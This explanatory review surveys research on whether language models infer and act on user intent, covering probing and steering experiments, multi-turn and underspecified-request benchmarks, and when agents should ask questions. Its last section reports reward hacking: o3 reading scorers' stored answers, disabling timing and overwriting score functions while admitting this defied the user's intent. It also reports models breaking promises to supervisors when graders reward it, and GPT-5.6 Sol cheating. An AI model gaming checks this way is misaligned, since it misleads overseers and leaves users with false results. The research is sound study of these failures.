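Without steering, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model honoured the wish for recognition in 65% of 60 messages. In the rest, it offered unrequested feedback, even though the probe identified the intent every time. Steering at half strength raised the rate to 82%, and at full strength to 98%. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. Three people, one of them Kwon, rated a sample of replies without knowing which were steered. By their majority vote, steering raised the rate from 71% to 100%.

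Three of the six models showed a clear gap of this kind, and the others mostly honoured the intent anyway:

| Model | Honours the wish for recognition | With steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern well. Phi-3.5-mini did best, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which Kwon probed but did not steer, followed the intent only 78% of the time.

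Kwon interprets the gap as a failure to act on an intent that the model already represents, and some details fit this. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe reaches 1.00 at layer 24, but steering has almost no effect there and only starts to work at layer 28. Kwon concedes that the same delay is common for information that models do act on. Instructions could also close the gap. An explicit prompt about what the sender wanted raised the rate to 93%, but a vague prompt to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

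A random push can also change what a model writes, so steering counts as evidence only if its effect is specific to the learned direction. Kwon compared the learned direction with 48 random directions of the same size on 24 messages. Pushing the small Qwen model towards "evaluate" produced feedback in 17 replies and pushing it towards "recognise" produced feedback in 3, a difference of 14. The largest difference from a random direction was 13. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the two differences were 16 and 15, so the learned direction had the larger effect in both models, but only by a single reply. The effect also wore off in the smallest model's longer replies, which acknowledged the person's work first and then drifted back into giving feedback.

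Steering changed the replies for the choice between support and help, but random directions changed them just as much, and Kwon reports this as a null result. The results were better for a contrast between people who wanted to vent and people who wanted a solution, where steering raised the small Qwen model's rate from 70% to 98%. However, those messages could be told apart by word count 79% of the time.

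Steering can also override a user's explicit request. Kwon steered models towards "recognise" on messages that asked for blunt criticism. The share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. This drop is expected if the direction represents the sender's intent, because the model would then treat a person who wants criticism as one who wants recognition, but it is also expected if the direction merely suppresses feedback. Kwon favours the intent explanation because the direction is nearly at right angles to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is relevant evidence, but Kwon estimated the second direction from an uneven set of replies and describes it as noisy.

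Harding's test for Use removes information from a hidden state, whereas steering adds to it. Steering therefore shows that a direction can influence the reply, but not that it normally does. In Kwon's unsteered results, the three models with a gap gave feedback to 35% to 43% of the people who wanted recognition and 68% to 80% of those who asked for criticism. Their replies therefore depended on the intent, but less than they should have. It remains uncertain whether the intent affected the replies through the direction that the probe found.

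Kwon worked alone, wrote most of the messages from templates, and did not steer any model with more than 14 billion parameters. The probe and the steering also worked on 23 freely written messages, but Kwon wrote those too. Other researchers would need to repeat the work with real users before readers could rely much on the exact figures.

The result fits an older experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who studied what characters in stories believe. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, either in front of her or without her seeing. A probe must predict whether Noor would accept a statement about what the pitcher contains. The right answer depends on both the statement and what she saw, so a simple word count shouldn't find it. In Mistral-7B, probes on most attention heads couldn't detect Noor's belief, but probes on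 some heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Steering raised the model's score on stories with a false belief from 33% to 66%, while random steering left it at 33%. It also lowered the score on stories with a true belief from 95% to 85%. Noor is a character in the text, and a model may not treat its user in the same way.

### Rewriting a model's picture of its user

Chen and colleagues had already used their control probes to steer answers towards a different kind of user. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), they measured how attributes in the text change the hidden states, and then how changing the hidden states alters the reply. The conversations were again role-played, so the problem with wording remains. Steering the hidden states towards language associated with luxury goods could change the advice without changing any model of the user.

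In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about 58,000 texts instead of using role-played users. Some were real conversations with chatbots, and the rest were prompts that try to get harmful answers. The researchers had each model answer multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes including gender, income, emotional state and whether the person meant harm. They treat the probabilities the model gave to the options as its "beliefs" about the user, even where those are false.

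The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy processes the conversation, and a trained map compresses its last hidden state into 128 numbers, 1/32 of the original size. The other copy receives only a question about the user, so its information about the user has to come from the 128 numbers, which a second trained map writes into its hidden state. Training adjusts both maps until this copy gives the same answers as a model that has read the conversation.

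Holmov and colleagues rewrite a belief, for example from "male" to "female", by adding the average difference between the numbers for the two groups. In Llama-3.1-8B this flipped 78% of the answers, compared with 21% for ordinary steering, which uses the full hidden state, and 13% for random changes of the same size. The new method also beat ordinary steering in two other models, by 23 and 13 percentage points, though in one of them random changes alone flipped 27% of the answers.

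When the researchers rewrote one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, 37% of the answers about the other twelve also changed. Some of these changes may reflect real associations, such as the one between education and income, but this spillover makes it hard to tell which belief caused a given change in behaviour.

The flip rates also cover only the kind of multiple-choice question used in training. A model whose answer flips to "female" might still write the same letter or plan the same trip. For ordinary requests, the paper gives single examples, such as a changed film recommendation, but no rates. Holmov and colleagues do find a broader effect on safety, where a model's refusal of a harmful request depends partly on the intent it attributes to the user. This matters more for the criterion of Use than the multiple-choice results do, because a refusal is a response to the user's request.

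Researchers often train probes on users who openly state an attribute, then apply them to conversations where nobody has stated it. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), for instance, starts from 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users disclose their gender, race and class. Results from Holmov and colleagues cast doubt on this shortcut. Their probes trained on stated cues in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 (out of 1) on similar texts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70 on both. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes were scored against the model's own belief in the natural conversations and against the stated cue in the others. But a probe that detects "I am a woman" may capture little of what the model infers when users don't state their gender.

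### A state that the model computes when asked

All these experiments rely on researchers knowing where in the text to look. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful about that assumption in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They showed models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then asked what one of the boxes contained. If a model kept a running list of every box's contents, as a person might, its last hidden state should reveal where each object is, whichever box the question was about.

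Tang and colleagues conclude that models gather the relevant pieces from the earlier text in parallel when the question arrives, rather than keeping track of all the boxes as they read. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy, where guessing gives about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, where guessing gives 50%.

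A model may likewise work out what a user wants only when it has to reply, so a probe that finds no trace of her wish in the middle of a conversation doesn't show that the model will ignore it. Kwon's probe is in the right place to detect intent worked out this late, because it reads the model's state immediately before the reply. If an agent keeps no standing record of what the user wants and reconstructs her intent from the text at each step, it depends on that text still being there and easy to find after several hundred commands.

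Gathering information late also causes specific errors. Tang and colleagues found that when an instruction removes an object from a box, the models mark that object as something to suppress everywhere, instead of only in that box. The researchers used this finding to predict mistakes, then confirmed that the models made them. An instruction that a user withdraws for one folder but not for another might cause similar errors, though objects in boxes are much simpler than user requests.

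### Wrong pictures of the user, and larger models

Harding's last criterion, Misrepresentation, is easy to satisfy for attributes of users. In Chen and colleagues' tests with real people, a mistaken inference about the user continued to shape the chatbot's answers. Holmov and colleagues averaged their 128 numbers over all conversations. The average decodes to a well-intentioned European man with a middle income and no political leanings, though only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence. Individual users' numbers stay fairly close to that average. A model that starts from this default will be wrong about most people in some respect.

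The best example comes from a much larger model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. Their tool also uses copies of the model. One copy describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to keep much of what the hidden state contains. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which attributes to look for.

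Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker appeared repeatedly in descriptions of the hidden states. It appeared before the message mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, references to that language appeared well before the model began writing in it.

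The researchers traced the fault to training examples in which somebody had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. The error is an example of the disjunction problem. During training, the state might have stood for "this message is a translation from Russian", which would often have been true. But the model used the state to choose the language of its reply. Judged by that use, the state wrongly represented an English speaker as someone who wanted an answer in Russian.

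This evidence has its own weakness, because the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, a description might name a particular Korean king when the text is only about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. They also edited a description and steered the model with the difference between the states rebuilt from the original and edited versions. When Opus 4.6 was going to end a rhyming couplet on "rabbit", this steering made it rhyme with "mouse" instead, but only about half the time.

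Kwon points out that the companies that build the largest models don't give access to hidden states, so few outsiders can run such experiments. Outsiders can still measure how a model's behaviour changes with the user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models who they were talking to and compared the answers. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 of the models reported less confidence that they would act as they had said than they did with ordinary users. The drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiments, with two Claude models, the visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. The output of leading models evidently depends on who the user seems to be, even when their written reasoning doesn't show it.

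## How well do models work out what users want from incomplete requests?

In a behavioural test, a researcher varies the user's goal, or how much of it the user states, and checks whether the model's answer still fits the goal. The easiest case for a model is a user who states everything but in unusual words, and the hardest is a user who hasn't noticed part of what the task requires.

### One intent in many wordings

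*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) presents a test of whether a model responds to a user's intent or to the wording of the request. The paper gives the example of a traveller in a hurry, who might ask for the quickest route to Terminal B, or complain that it is far away and ask about shortcuts. A model that responds to intent should give the same answer to both requests, and a different one when the traveller asks how crowded the terminal is.

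The test uses questions with numerical answers and splits the variation in those answers into three parts:

*Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]*

Here *v* is the answer, *I* the intent and *p* the exact prompt. The first part measures how much the average answer varies between intents. The second measures how much it varies between phrasings of the same intent. The third measures the chance variation between answers to the identical prompt. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to 1.

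Suppose travellers ask how many minutes to allow for a walk, some to a near terminal and some to a far one, and each group uses two phrasings. The model's answers average 10 and 12 minutes for the two near-terminal phrasings, and 20 and 22 for the two far-terminal ones. Repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 1. The averages for the two intents are 11 and 21, each 5 away from the overall average of 16, so intent contributes 5² = 25 to the total variance. Each phrasing's average is 1 away from the average for its intent, so wording contributes 1² = 1, and chance contributes the remaining 1. Intent accounts for 25/27 of the variance, or about 93%.

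Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write 24 questions that call for a rough estimate, on subjects such as travel, health and personal finance. They gave each question 12 sets of details and treated each set as a separate intent. To get different phrasings, they translated the questions through a chain of other languages and back into English, then filtered out versions whose meaning had changed. Five open models answered each prompt 25 times.

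Intent explained about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models, which were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their answers varied mostly by chance. Intent explained about 50% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and in two of Google's Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion. Wording also affected the larger models' answers more. Size mattered less among the larger models, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

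The share depends on how far apart the researchers set the intents, so a share of 50% doesn't mean that a model understood half of the requests. If the far terminal were only two minutes further than the near one, with averages of 12 and 14, intent would contribute a third, even though the model would be as steady as before. The shares are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but much less useful on their own.

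The method also measures consistency rather than correctness, as Kunievsky and Evans stress. A model that doubled every walking time would get the same three shares. Because the intents differed in details that the prompt stated, such as the income in a question about tax, a high share for intent shows that a model consistently interprets what users write, but not that it can fill in what they leave out.

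### A request spread over several messages

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The split version starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one further fact per message.

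Suppose Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but eight melt every hour. Jay gains 12 an hour, so reaching 60 takes five hours. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will give three hours, and then has to replace its own answer once it is told.

All 15 models scored lower when the request arrived in pieces than when they received the complete instruction, by 39% on average. Information lost in splitting the request did not cause the drop, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

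The models mainly became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Scores in the good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A user who gets one good result from such a request has therefore learned little about what she will get next time.

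Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to models proposing full solutions too early, filling gaps with assumptions, building on their own wrong answers, and giving too much weight to the first and last messages. In tests about objects in boxes, Tang and colleagues found that models assemble what they need from the text only when they have to answer. If that is also true here, a wrong early answer harms later ones because it stays in the text. Restating the user's facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still well short of the 93% it reached with the complete instruction.

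Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis that models are unreliable. They use the same kind of sum over possible intents as in the essay example to separate how well a model infers an intent from how well it carries out an intent it understands. They argue that the model's ability to do the task stays roughly constant, but its inference fails because users leave things out and the model assumes they want what an average user would want. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap.

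Their remedy is a second language model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request. It works from general guidelines, which another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. Liu and colleagues tested it on four of the original six tasks:

| Model | Complete request | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
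| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

These results suggest that the models failed mainly at working out the request, not because information was missing. The rewriting model received the conversation and some general advice but no other facts about the task, so whatever it put into the complete request was either in the conversation or could be inferred from it. In this kind of test, the simulated user eventually gives all the information to a model that keeps failing.

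Training also seems to help more than Liu and colleagues expected. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for holding back an answer when it lacks information. With this training, a measure of how well performance holds up when requests are split into pieces rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that training a model on its own behaviour with complete requests can largely close the gap. Its evidence comes from five models, including Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 100 instructions per task.

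The problem had eased only slightly in commercial models by early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, and the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The retest predates GPT-6, so the newest models could lose less. But Laban suspects that real conversations go worse than simulated ones, because real users change their minds.

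### Requirements that the user hasn't noticed

The divided requests contain everything the model needs by the end. In other cases, the user never states a requirement because she doesn't know about it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the shop's logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation is lost, so retrying would usually charge the customer twice.

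Charging each customer once, like keeping the forgotten accounts, is part of only the user's underlying goal. The agent can still discover this requirement by reading the logs.

The researchers examined 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in those sessions, human annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% before the user stated them.

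For the 52% figure, the annotators counted everything the session had revealed up to that point, including error messages and the results of the agent's earlier work, so an agent could not necessarily have foreseen half of the missing requirements at the start. The count also includes both requirements the user hadn't noticed and ones she knew about but hadn't mentioned. The other 48% had to come from the user, whether she volunteered them or the agent asked.

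Liu and colleagues then built TiGanEval, a set of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a program can check, and an agent can discover all of them from the project's code, its records or experiments. In one condition, the agent gets an instruction that states all five. In the other, it gets a message from an owner, played by a language model, who knows only some of the facts and may be wrong about the cause of a problem.

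The researchers tested eight leading models from mid-2026, including three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI but none from Anthropic or Google. On their first attempt, the models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks when given the full instruction, but in only 3% to 28% when given the partial one. Each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, with GPT-5.6-Sol dropping from 64% to 11%.

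The scoring makes the loss look larger than it would in ordinary use, because an agent fails a task if it misses even one requirement. The average share of requirements met fell by less, between 23 and 43 percentage points. The partial instructions also left out an unusual amount. They covered none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, and they never covered more than two. In the SWE-chat sample, 44% of opening instructions covered everything that turned out to matter.

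Even so, the models could infer a good deal when told to. In the main runs, the agent had instructions to treat the owner's messages as evidence about the project. In a comparison, it had instructions to treat them as the complete specification and add nothing. The average share of requirements met on the first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points higher with the first instructions. Users of such a model can get part of this gain by telling it to look for what they may have missed.

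If an attempt failed, the simulated owner described a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and the agent tried again. On their next attempt, the models fixed between 37% and 59% of the problems the owner had reported. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner complained about them. Most of the improvement therefore came after the owner reported a failure, and in real use such failures could harm customers.

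### What the failed runs had overlooked

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from all twelve models they tested, including four small ones. In 72 of them, the main fault was in how the agent handled evidence about the requirements:

- In 25 runs the agent made up its own rule where the project already documented one, and kept to it through later attempts.
- In 21 runs the agent replayed a record, the output showed the violation, and the agent never changed the code.
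- In 11 runs it repaired the case that the owner had reported but not the rule behind it.
- In 10 runs it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the project's records contradicted it.
- In 5 runs it never ran the test that would have settled the matter.

Another 24 runs broke down altogether, for example in a loop of identical commands, and most of those came from the small models.

The repairs that were too narrow show how a complaint differs from a requirement. In one task, the owner reports that a program sometimes finishes reading a response without releasing its network connection. The full requirement is to close the connection exactly once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and to refuse to read a response again after closing it. An agent that repairs and tests only the reported case passes its own test but still fails the task.

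The 21 runs in which the violation appeared on screen are more worrying, because the agent had the decisive evidence in its context. The audit doesn't show whether the model failed to connect the output with the owner's goal or saw the connection but didn't act on it. Testing for deliberate cheating, where a model knows what the user wants and games the check instead, requires different experiments.

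Making the agent plan first didn't raise its success rate. Before acting, the agent went through a separate phase in which it could only investigate, ask questions and then write a plan. The success rate stayed at 3% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell for the other two models tested, from 22% to 17% and from 25% to 22%. The agents often stopped investigating too soon and then carried out an incomplete plan.

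### What agents learn by asking

When the user does know what she wants, an agent can ask her. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 100 tasks adapted from jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files, can ask any number of questions, and then has to build the software without further help.

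After the questions, the researchers run two copies of the agent from the same point. One builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test for the job to count as delivered. The other answers about five questions per job on what the client wants, and gets half credit for answers that are right but incomplete. Because the copies are separate, the copy that writes the code can't get hints from these questions.

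GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures, with 87.5% for understanding and 67% for delivery:

| Model | Understanding score | Individual requirements built correctly | Whole jobs delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 88.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 86.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 84.4% | 57% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 85.9% | 55% |
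| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 82.4% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 82.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 82.7% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 77.8% | 39% |

Astra built about the same share of requirements correctly as it explained correctly. The gap between 87.5% and 67% arises because the first figure is an average over requirements, while the second is the share of jobs with no errors. With five requirements per job and an 88.5% chance of getting each one right, independent errors would leave 0.885⁵, or about 54%, of jobs flawless. Astra did better than that because its errors tended to fall in the same jobs.

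Depending on the model, the agent explained between 6.1% and 7.8% of all requirements correctly but implemented them wrongly. In one job, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for malformed historical data and return an empty result for a valid but empty history. But its code first converted the input to a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty history, so the program reported no error.

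Agents also sometimes built a requirement correctly after explaining it incompletely or wrongly. But requirements that an agent explained correctly passed their tests 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% for those it explained wrongly. An explanation before the work starts is therefore useful evidence about the result, but it doesn't replace testing.

Two models delivered far more jobs when they could ask the client questions. Li and colleagues ran these models, both among the cheaper ones, with no client contact, with the usual questions, and with the complete requirements from the start. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered 6% of jobs without contact, 49% after asking questions and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash delivered 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed between half and two thirds of the gap between having no contact and having the complete requirements.

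The agents stopped asking questions too early. When they ended the conversation, the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the first message, depending on the model. The agents could infer some of the others from the project files. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents got it clearly wrong 3% to 6% of the time.

All the clients were simulated, and they were better informed than most real ones. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client and had the complete requirements, and a second copy checked each reply before the agent received it. The checker sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions for revision, and 46% of those went from wrong to right, which kept the agent from being misled on about one question in 17. Real clients have no such checker, and some don't know the answer, but they may volunteer information that the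 simulated client would give only if asked.

On small programming problems, agents come closer to asking everything they should. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) took 750 problems and made each one unclear in three ways, by removing its goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT5-Coder scored highest at covering the main points of the user's intent in a first reply, with 0.867 out of 1. Its first questions covered only 66.1% of the missing technical conditions, but it recovered 95.1% of them over a longer conversation. Unlike a short function, which has few hidden conditions, a paid job may have many that the agent has no reason to suspect until it starts work.

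In SWE-Clar, agents did worse when they could alternate between coding and asking questions. GPT-5.6 Luna's delivery rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. They also explained the requirements less accurately at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up the current requirements with assumptions they had already replaced. That would fit the earlier finding that models build on their own wrong answers, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

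### When to ask

Questions take up the user's time and delay the work. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misread the request, *L* the cost of acting on a misreading and *k* the cost of a question. Acting at once costs *p × L* on average. Asking first costs *k*, assuming that the answer settles the matter. So the agent should ask when

*p × L > k*

Suppose an agent asked to delete "old backups" takes that to mean anything over thirty days old, and there is a 20% chance that the user meant something else. If answering a question would take the user two minutes, the agent should ask whenever fixing a mistaken deletion would take more than ten. Restoring the files from the server's thirty-day store might take an hour, so the expected time lost by guessing is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, six times as long as answering the question. If the deletion were permanent, the case for asking would be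 far stronger.

Asking may not be worthwhile when nobody is there to reply. If the agent works at night and would have to wait eight hours for an answer, and the whole delay counts as lost time, a misreading would have to waste more than 40 hours to justify asking. The agent often has a better option than waiting or guessing. For example, it can delete the copies that are old under every reasonable interpretation and leave the doubtful ones until morning.

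An agent may also need to check an interpretation after something has gone wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe a traveller who asks for a flight "Not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. When the traveller rejects the flight it proposes, the assistant learns that some earlier interpretation was wrong, but not which one. Their system, Loci, considers every flight that the traveller might really want and estimates how likely each is. The score of an interpretation is the total probability of the flights it ruled out:

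*cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]*

Here *b(x)* is the probability that the traveller wants flight *x*, and *ℓᵢ(x)* is 1 if interpretation *i* allows that flight and 0 if it excludes it. The interpretation with the highest score is the most suspect. If that score is low, Loci keeps all its interpretations. If it is middling, Loci checks that interpretation with the user, and if it is high, Loci drops the interpretation without asking.

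The two thresholds follow from the same arithmetic as the rule for asking. Suppose a check takes one message, keeping a wrong interpretation adds five and dropping a correct one adds four. If *c* is the chance that the interpretation is wrong, checking is better than keeping it when *c* × 5 > 1, and better than dropping it when (1 − *c*) × 4 > 1. So the assistant should check when *c* is between 20% and 75%. In conversations where the errors arose naturally, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to recover than the best alternative that Morosini and colleagues tried. But the method needs a list of everything the user might want, which is easier to draw up for flights than for a software project.

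By this standard, the agents in SWE-Clar probably asked too few questions. Complete requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's delivery rate by 26 percentage points. If a failed job wastes its full price of at least $4,000, the missing information cost an average of at least 0.26 × $4,000 = $1,040 per job. Stopping early would make sense only if getting the remaining answers cost more than that. The estimate is crude because clients can often repair a failed job for less than its full price, but a few more questions would rarely cost $1,040.

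Those agents had instructions to ask. *SWE-Clar* and *ClarEval* both make asking part of the task, so they don't measure how often an agent would ask on its own. The best indication comes from Laban and colleagues, who gave their models no advice about asking and found that the models tended to offer a full solution too soon. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, a measure of how well models hold back when they should rose from 33.5% to 73.4% after special training. An agent without that training would probably guess what "old" means, even where a two-minute question would save six times as much time as it took.

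Asking the user what she means by "old" would not save last year's accounts, because she has forgotten that they are there. If the agent asked whether she needs anything on the disk, she would say no. TiGanEval likewise instructed its simulated owners to answer "I do not know" when a question went beyond their knowledge and to send the agent back to the project. The rule still applies, with the burden of a search in place of the burden of a question. An agent can list the files that exist in only one copy in a few seconds, and once it has found the accounts, it can ask the user a question that she can answer.

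## Do models act on an intent they have understood?

A model can work out what a user wants and still do something else. Kwon's small models gave criticism to people who wanted recognition, although a probe could detect that wish in the models' hidden states, and the agents in *SWE-Clar* explained some requirements correctly and then implemented them incorrectly. Those failures could be slips, but a slip is a less likely explanation when an agent takes a shortcut that its user would obviously reject and admits as much when asked.

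### What o3 did and what it answered

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in its own evaluations. Most involve o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025.

In one task, o3 had to write a program that does a calculation quickly on a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer to check o3's against. o3's program searched the running software for that answer and returned it without calculating anything. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the function that computed its score with one that always reported success.

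Older systems also found shortcuts, but without any understanding of what their designers wanted. METR gives the example of a system that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners without any general knowledge of the objects in the game. Lack of understanding is a weaker explanation for o3's shortcuts. After o3 proposed one of its shortcuts, METR asked it whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted.

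An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR added instructions to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times, but the instructions made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR expects that o3 could tell the story was contrived. METR knows of only one person who cheated like this on its tasks, even though it paid people more for higher scores.

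### Passing the tests without serving the user

o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks, so the habit presumably came from training, where developers reward a model for whatever a grader accepts. The grader may be a set of tests, a reward model or a person.

Suppose a user wants a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. That is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The grader runs three tests, and one of them contains a mistake. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10 it expects 3, but the median is 2.5. An agent that can read the tests might write any of these programs:

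| Program | Tests passed | Result for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computes the median | 2 of 3 | Right for every list |
| Computes the median, but returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 10 | 3 of 3 | Wrong for one list |
| Stores the three expected answers and returns 0 for any other list | 3 of 3 | Wrong for almost every list |

If the grader gives a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the only program that does what the user wants gets 0. Correcting the faulty test would fix that, but the program with the stored answers would still get 1, because the agent would store 2.5 instead of 3.

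Suppose that 2% of training problems contain a faulty test. A model that always writes correct code gets an average reward of 0.98. A model that writes incorrect code only when it needs to pass a faulty test gets 1, so training favours the second behaviour. The two models write the same programs on the other 98% of problems, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at those programs. Cheating has a larger advantage if some problems are too hard for the model, because an honest failure gets no reward and stored answers get full reward.

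A model could pick up such a habit without representing its grader, for example by learning to mark difficult tests as "skip". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then got a coding task that it couldn't finish without a certain tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

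Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines a "grader gap" for any behaviour *f*:

*gap = rate of f (grader rewards f, developer opposes it) − rate of f (grader opposes f, developer wants it)*

Here *f* is breaking the promise. A version of o3 saved late in training broke it 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For a version saved early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The trend was similar for trivial matters of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little.

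These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the model that people used. They do support the mechanism, because the same model became more responsive to the grader as training continued. As a basic check of the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. As expected, the gap was larger, at 86 points compared with 33 for the original model.

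### How often newer agents cheat

Cheating has not disappeared as models have become more capable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, this made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

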